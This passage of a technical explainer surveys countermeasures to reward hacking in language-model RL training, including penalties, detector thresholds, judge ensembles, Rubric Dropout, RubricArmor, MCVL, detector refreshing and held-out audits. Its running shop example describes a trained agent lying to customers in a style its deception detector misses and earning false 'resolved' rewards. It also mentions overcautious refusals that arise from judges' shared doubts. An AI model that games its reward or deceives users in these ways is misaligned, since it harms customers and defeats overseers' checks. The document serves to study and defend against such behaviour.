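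A penalty strong enough to prevent overoptimization can also limit how much the model improves. In *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023) trained a 1.4-billion-parameter language model against a single reward model. Only a penalty weight of 0.2 stopped the gold score from declining late in training, but it also reduced performance considerably.

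*Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) tested another penalty, gradient regularization, which discourages large gradients during training. The policy solved mathematics problems, and a small language model judged its answers. Without any penalty, the judge's score rose sharply while accuracy peaked early, because the policy had learned to add meaningless formatting. A KL penalty and gradient regularization both prevented the worst of this exploitation, and gradient regularization led to better final performance. According to the paper, however, gradient regularization could cause reward hacking with some reward functions.

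Early stopping requires a signal for when to stop, since the training judge's score can keep rising after the gold score peaks. The measure Δ that Mahmoud and colleagues tracked could provide this signal without a gold judge. Early stopping can't help if optimizing the proxy never improves the true reward.

Off-policy methods such as DPO make it harder to discover missed lies, but also better honest answers.

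### Setting thresholds by polarity

Polarity determines which way to move a detector's threshold. In the shop, a developer can lower the threshold for reporting "deceive" and raise the one for "resolved". These changes make false accepts rarer but false rejects more common.

Suppose lowering the detector's threshold raises the share of lies it catches in the missed style from 10 to 40 percent. Lying then earns 0.95 × 0.60 = 0.57, less than the 0.70 for honest service. But if the new threshold also flags a fifth of honest conversations, honest service earns only 0.70 × 0.80 = 0.56, and lying again earns more reward. Sending flagged conversations to a reliable reviewer, as Cundy and Gleave's scheme does, removes this problem but costs more.

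Thresholds also don't transfer well between detectors. *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL* (2026) sets them separately for each judge and each training environment, because different judges' scores fall in different parts of the same 0–10 scale.

A developer can also check for known weaknesses before training starts. *Which Loopholes Get Found?* (2026) runs each judge in the exact configuration used for training and measures how often it accepts certain kinds of worthless answer. The number of wrongly rewarded responses also depends on how often the policy already writes such answers. For one judge, the two rates together implied fewer than 0.17 wrongly rewarded responses per training step, or about 50 over a 300-step run. The researchers considered this too few to justify a training run against that judge. Such an audit covers only the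 kinds of answer that someone thought to test.

Thresholds also can't correct for repeated readings of the same object. Correcting for them requires a method that uses the whole history, such as Temporal Dependency Modelling.

### Ensembles with a conservative vote

If detectors make different mistakes, a policy that fools one of them may not fool the others. Coste and colleagues trained five reward models on the same data with different random seeds and combined their scores in three ways: the average, the lowest score, and the average minus a penalty for disagreement,

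$$R=\frac1k\sum_{i=1}^{k}R_i-\lambda\,\frac1k\sum_{i=1}^{k}\Big(R_i-\frac1k\sum_{j=1}^{k}R_j\Big)^2$$

Averaging the models' scores gives weak protection because one very high score can outweigh the others. Using the lowest score is safe as long as at least one model doesn't overrate the response.

With best-of-n sampling up to n = 12,500, the gold score did not decline under the two conservative methods, even when a quarter of the training labels were wrong. With those noisy labels, it did decline under averaging. Under reinforcement learning, the conservative methods also needed a KL penalty, but a weight of 0.01 was enough, a twentieth of what a single reward model needed. This penalty did not noticeably reduce performance.

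For yes-or-no propositions, the conservative way to combine detectors' votes depends on whether the proposition describes something undesirable or desirable. The shop should count a message as deceptive if any detector flags it, but count a complaint as resolved only if all the detectors agree. Both rules increase false rejects. If three deception detectors each independently flag 2 percent of honest messages, at least one of them will flag 5.9 percent.

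Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, were less optimistic, partly because they used human preferences instead of labels from a gold model. They compared ensembles whose members differed only in the random seed for fine-tuning with ensembles whose members were also pretrained separately. In a summarization test with best-of-n sampling, an evaluator preferred the selected summary to the original policy's in 85.3 percent of cases with a single reward model, 87.3 percent with the fine-tuning ensemble and 90 percent with the pretraining ensemble.

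Even ensemble members that were pretrained separately shared some errors. Policies trained for helpfulness began to write lists in about half of their answers, although only about 8 percent of the answers in the preference data were lists. Summaries doubled in length under one objective, but became shorter and left out numbers under another that rewarded factual accuracy. All five members scored these changes as improvements, so neither averaging their scores nor combining them more conservatively could have prevented the changes.

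### Why more judges add so little

Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, work out how much protection an average loses when errors are correlated. If J judges have errors of equal variance and average correlation ρ, they are worth only

$$J_{\text{eff}}=\frac{J}{1+(J-1)\rho}$$

independent judges. As J grows, this approaches 1/ρ, so with a correlation of 0.5 no number of judges is worth more than two.

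Afrin and Shihab found that four reward models were equivalent to about 1.5 independent ones. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026), nine language-model judges were equivalent to 2.18 independent judges, and even an unlimited number with the same average correlation would be equivalent to fewer than 2.6. All nine were wrong on 51 of about 1,000 items, whereas fewer than one would be expected if their errors were independent.

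Disagreement between judges cannot reveal the errors they share. Write judge j's score as r_j = q + e_j, where q is true quality and e_j the error. Then for any amount h,

$$r_j=(q+h)+(e_j-h)$$

An ensemble of judges gives the same scores to a response that is better by h and to one that every judge overrates by h. A developer needs evidence from outside the ensemble to tell these apart. A single stronger judge isn't enough, because its errors look the same as errors shared by the whole ensemble. Two outside judges with independent errors would solve this in theory. In practice, the scores of two held-out judges had a rank correlation of 0.42 on mathematics problems and −0.21 on open-ended prompts, where they tended slightly to rank responses in opposite orders.

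Afrin and Shihab also tested the practical benefit by having up to five judges choose among 32 answers to each mathematics problem. The five judges together chose a correct answer 2.8 percentage points more often than single judges on average, and overrated the chosen answers less. No method of combining the scores clearly beat the plain average. Averaging five judges' scores selected a correct answer on only 10 percent of the test problems, although about 37 percent had a correct one among the 32. The generator was very small and the judges only selected answers, so the test doesn't show what happens when a policy trains against the ensemble.

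*Blind Spots Travel, Knowledge Stays Home* (2026) found that a doubt shared by several judges led the trained model to refuse requests, and that using a jury of judges preserved the doubt.

### Rubric Dropout

A fixed rubric rewards the same shortcut at every training step. Rubric Dropout, the remedy that Yang and colleagues tested, makes the rewarded criteria change from step to step:

1. The policy writes 16 responses to a prompt, and the judge marks every criterion as usual.
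2. A program randomly removes a fraction f of the criteria, but always keeps at least three.
3. The remaining criteria determine the reward for all 16 responses.
4. At the next training step, the program makes a new random choice.

If m_k is 1 for a criterion that stays and 0 for one that the program removes, the reward is

$$\tilde R=\frac{\sum_k m_k w_k\,\hat g_k}{\sum_k m_k w_k}$$

All 16 responses need the same selection because GRPO compares them with one another. The method requires no extra calls to the judge, and evaluation always uses the full rubric.

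Dropout doesn't make a shortcut less profitable on average. Before GRPO rescales the rewards, the expected advantage of every response shrinks by the same factor, 1 − f. What dropout adds is noise, with variance

$$f(1-f)\sum_k w_k^2\,\delta_k^2$$

where δ_k is the difference between the response's mark on criterion k and the group average. The noise is largest when a response's advantage depends on one heavily weighted criterion, which may slow the learning of narrow shortcuts more than that of broad improvements. Yang and colleagues present this as an intuition, not an established mechanism.

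The table shows results for the 8-billion-parameter model. Late scores are averages over steps 400 to 600.

| | No dropout | 30% dropout | 50% dropout |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medical, best gold score | 31.2 | 30.9 | 31.5 |
| Medical, late gold score | 28.2 | 29.2 | 30.1 |
| Medical, late overclaim | 40.4 | 38.9 | 37.2 |
| Science, best gold score | 67.5 | 69.4 | 69.8 |
| Science, late gold score | 50.4 | 56.8 | 57.4 |
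| Science, late overclaim | 37.3 | 29.8 | 29.5 |

Dropout reduced the decline but didn't stop it. In science, the gold score fell 21.5 points from its peak without dropout and 16.4 points with 50 percent dropout. The peak scores were similar with and without dropout, so dropout is more useful to a developer who can't tell when to stop. A developer with a gold judge could stop at the peak and would gain little from it.

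Removing 60 percent of the criteria lowered the late medical score to 27.7, slightly below the result without dropout. An alternative method that gives more weight to the criteria on which responses differ most scored even lower, at 27.0.

Near-duplicate criteria weaken the method, because when one is dropped, the other can still reward the same shortcut. Dropout at 50 percent removes both only a quarter of the time. Block Dropout groups criteria with similar wording and removes them together. It raised the late gold score by a further 0.8 to 2.8 points across two subjects and three model sizes.

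These smaller gains are uncertain because most configurations had only one run. Yang and colleagues repeated one, the 4-billion-parameter medical model with 50 percent ordinary dropout, and its two runs scored 26.2 and 23.1. The model without dropout scored 23.2, so dropout appears to help clearly in one run and not at all in the other. Block Dropout's 2.8-point gain comes from the same configuration and shrinks to about 0.9 when both runs of each method are included. The 6-to-7-point gains in science are more convincing.

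Dropout is a poor fit for a short safety specification such as G(not harm). It is better suited to long rubrics with many partly overlapping requirements. If dropout removed "deceive" from a training step, even lies that the detector normally catches would earn 0.95, compared with 0.70 for honest service, and training would reinforce them. Yang and colleagues suggest exempting essential criteria from dropout but did not test this.

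### Repairing the criteria before training

Making a judge more accurate doesn't fix a wrong criterion. *Rubric Armor* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) presents RubricArmor, a system that looks for flawed criteria before training begins. It alternates between attack and repair.

In the attack step, a language model writes a response meant to satisfy the current rubric despite a serious defect. The attack succeeds if the response gets full marks and a separate quality judge confirms the defect. In the repair step, another model revises the rubric. The system accepts the revision only if the bad response now fails at least one criterion and a reviewing model finds that the valid criteria are intact. The loop runs for at most seven rounds and ends early after three rounds without an accepted revision.

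In the earlier shop example, an adversarial reply could meet the criterion "explains the refund policy" by including the whole policy. The repaired criterion would require the reply to state whether this customer gets a refund and when it will arrive.

Yang, Zhang and colleagues measured how often the rubrics gave the better of two responses the higher score. RubricArmor averaged 77.1 percent over nine test sets, compared with 74.0 percent for the best alternative and 70.1 percent for rubrics that a model wrote directly. Both parts of the attack mattered. The average fell to 71.7 percent when the attacker described possible defects without writing a response, and to 72.8 percent when it wrote responses without deliberate defects. The number of criteria barely grew, so the gain came from better criteria rather than longer rubrics.

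Policies trained on the repaired rubrics also scored best on 13 of 15 combinations of model and measure. For the smallest policy, the length-corrected win rate rose from 15.6 to 24.3 percent, compared with 22.8 percent for the best alternative. But the researchers did not track a gold score against the training reward, so these results are only indirect evidence of less exploitation.

The method requires many model calls for each rubric. It also relies on the quality judge, whose mistakes can end up in the repaired criteria. In the main experiments, one model filled all the roles except marking the criteria, so a defect that this model couldn't recognize was likely to survive every round.

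### Filtering what the agent learns from

*Modification-Considering Value Learning for Reward Hacking Mitigation in RL* (Opryshko, Jain and Gilitschenski, 2026) leaves the reward unchanged and controls which experiences the agent may learn from. The method, MCVL, works with agents that store past steps in a buffer and learn from them repeatedly. Before training, the agent learns a model of the reward, R_ψ, and an estimate of future value, Q_θ, from steps that contain no reward hacking.

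When a new step brings a reward that differs noticeably from the model's prediction, MCVL makes two copies of the agent. One copy trains for a while on the existing buffer, and the other trains for equally long on the buffer plus the new step. MCVL then simulates both resulting policies and scores them with the agent's current estimates:

$$\hat G=\sum_{t=0}^{n-1}\gamma^t R_\psi(s_t,a_t)+\gamma^n Q_\theta(s_n,a_n)$$

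MCVL adds the step to the buffer only if the copy that learned from it scores at least as well as the copy that did not. Otherwise, it discards the step and restarts the episode.

Suppose these scores, Ĵ, are always within ε of the true return J*. If π₊ is the policy trained with the new step and π₀ the one trained without it, acceptance implies

$$J^*(\pi_+)\ge\hat J(\pi_+)-\varepsilon\ge\hat J(\pi_0)-\varepsilon\ge J^*(\pi_0)-2\varepsilon$$

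An accepted step can therefore make the forecast policy worse by at most 2ε. The guarantee is only as good as the estimates.

In one test, the agent was supposed to move a box upwards, but a faulty tile gave it 5 extra points. An ordinary agent kept using the tile, which moved the box down. MCVL rejected those steps. Across four grid worlds and three simulated robot tasks, MCVL performed about as well as an agent trained on the true reward. Training with MCVL on the robot tasks took 1.8 to 4.2 times as long as usual.

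Opryshko and colleagues also calculated whether a penalty for moving away from a safe policy could have worked in the grid worlds. In one of them, no penalty weight ranked the best policy above both the safe policy and the hacking one. A weight large enough to prevent hacking also prevented any improvement on the safe policy.

However, much of MCVL's benefit may come from the clean data. When Opryshko and colleagues removed the filter and trained agents directly on the reward model learned from that data, the agents matched those trained on the true reward in five of the seven tasks. MCVL also fails if its estimates already favour the bad behaviour. This would be a problem in the shop if the same deception detector had labelled the supposedly clean conversations, because the agent would have learned to value the style the detector misses. A false "resolved" might not trigger the comparison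 at all, since it earns the same reward of 1 as a real resolution. Training two copies of a language model for every suspicious conversation would also take a lot of compute, and the experiments did not include language models.

### Refreshing the detector

A detector trained on old behaviour becomes less reliable as the policy changes. One response is to collect and label the policy's current outputs, retrain the detector on them, and then train the policy again. According to *Reinforcement Learning in GUI Agents* (2026), a survey of agents that operate computer interfaces, WebRL does this by training its reward model on the agent's own recent attempts, but the survey describes robustness under continued optimization as an open problem.

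In *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025) ran four such rounds with small language models. In each round, the current policy answered 1,000 prompts, and a larger gold model labelled pairs of its answers. After the first round, policies far from their starting point fell to negative gold scores, but after four rounds, policies at the same distance kept positive scores.

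Keeping the data from all rounds worked better than using only the newest. Restarting the policy from its original state each round also worked better. Policies that continued from the previous round often failed to recover from earlier over-optimization, even with a better reward model. Most of the improvement came in the first three rounds, and a small gap between the proxy and gold scores remained after the fourth.

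In one round in the shop, the trained policy might produce 1,000 conversations, 850 of which contain lies in the missed style. The detector flags only 85 of those 850. Reviewers with access to the order records label all 1,000 correctly, and the developers add these labels to the old data. The retrained detector catches 90 percent of lies in that style, so lying that way now earns 0.95 × 0.10 = 0.095, far below the 0.70 for honest service.

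The developers then restart the policy and train it again. Suppose it finds another style of lying, and the new detector catches 20 percent of those lies. Lying in this style earns 0.76, which is more than honest service earns, so the developers need another round. They can stop once the detector catches more than 26 percent of lies in every style that training can find, because honest service then earns more than lying.

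If the reviewers instead see only the chat and recognize just 15 percent of lies in the new style, the new data labels the other 85 percent as honest. A detector that learned these labels perfectly would also catch only 15 percent, and lying would earn 0.81, more than before the retraining. Further rounds would push the policy from lies that reviewers recognize towards lies they don't, and would add more false labels to the data. The process may keep moving from one mistake to the next or settle on a lie that reviewers always believe. In either case, the detector can look accurate because its developers test it against the same reviewers' labels.

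Wolf and colleagues could not observe this problem because the gold model that supplied their labels also defined the true score. Their results show what refreshing can achieve when the labels are correct.

### Checks that stay out of training

To find such errors, developers need evidence unaffected by training. They can exclude at least one detector and a sample of human labels from both the reward and the choice of which model version to keep. Afrin and Shihab consider two outside checks most credible when they work differently, such as an exact program and a held-out judge. In the shop, developers could check refunds against payment records, while reviewers use the order records to check honesty.

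Auditing each proposition separately also helps, because an average over all of them can hide a detector that has stopped working. Undeserved rewards come only from accepted conversations, so reviewers can sample those and use each proposition's polarity to decide which error to look for, whether missed harm, missed deception or a false report of resolution. If they find no missed lies in 300 randomly chosen accepted conversations, they can be about 95 percent confident that fewer than 1 percent of accepted conversations contain one. To find false alarms, they need a separate sample of rejected conversations.

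A reward machine makes disputed rewards easier to investigate because developers can log the labels and the machine state at every step. This is the log for the earlier conversation about the broken kettle, with a reviewer's labels added:

| Step | Detectors' label | Machine state afterwards | Reviewer's label |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. The agent asks for the order number | None | Working | None |
| 2. The agent falsely says the shop never refunds kettles | None | Working | deceive |
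| 3. The customer takes a small voucher | resolved | Accepted, reward 1 | None |

The reviewer can trace the undeserved reward to a missed "deceive" at step 2 and a false "resolved" at step 3. A program can then rerun the reward machine with one label corrected at a time. Correcting either label lowers the reward to 0, so the agent needed both errors to earn it. A single score for the whole conversation would show that something had gone wrong but not which labels were wrong.

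If the reviewer agrees with every label and the outcome is still bad, the fault is in the specification. Reviewers must therefore judge the outcome as well as the labels. For example, an agent that steers customers away from reporting injuries would produce a log with no detector errors.

The table compares the countermeasures by the kind of error they address. A persistent error is one that a single detector repeats in the same kind of situation, and a shared error also affects the other detectors or the people who label the data.

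| Countermeasure | Random errors | Persistent errors | Shared errors | Wrong criterion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| KL penalty, early stopping or off-policy training | Little effect | Makes them harder to find | Makes them harder to find | Limits the damage |
| Thresholds set by polarity | Trades false accepts for false rejects | Helps if scores are near the threshold | Helps if scores are near the threshold | No |
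| Ensemble with a conservative vote | Fewer false accepts, more false rejects | Helps if another detector is right | No | No |
| Rubric Dropout | No, it adds noise | Slows exploitation of single criteria | May slow exploitation | May help if the other criteria are sound |
| RubricArmor | No | Helps if clearer wording prevents the error | No, if its quality judge shares them | Yes, if its quality judge sees the defect |
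| MCVL | Little effect | Helps if its clean data is correct | No, if they are in the clean data | Helps only if the clean data shows the intended behaviour |
| Refreshing the detector | Some help from extra data | Yes, with correct labels | No, if the labellers share them | No |
| Held-out detectors and human audits | Measures them | Finds them | Finds them only with independent evidence | Finds it if reviewers judge the outcome |
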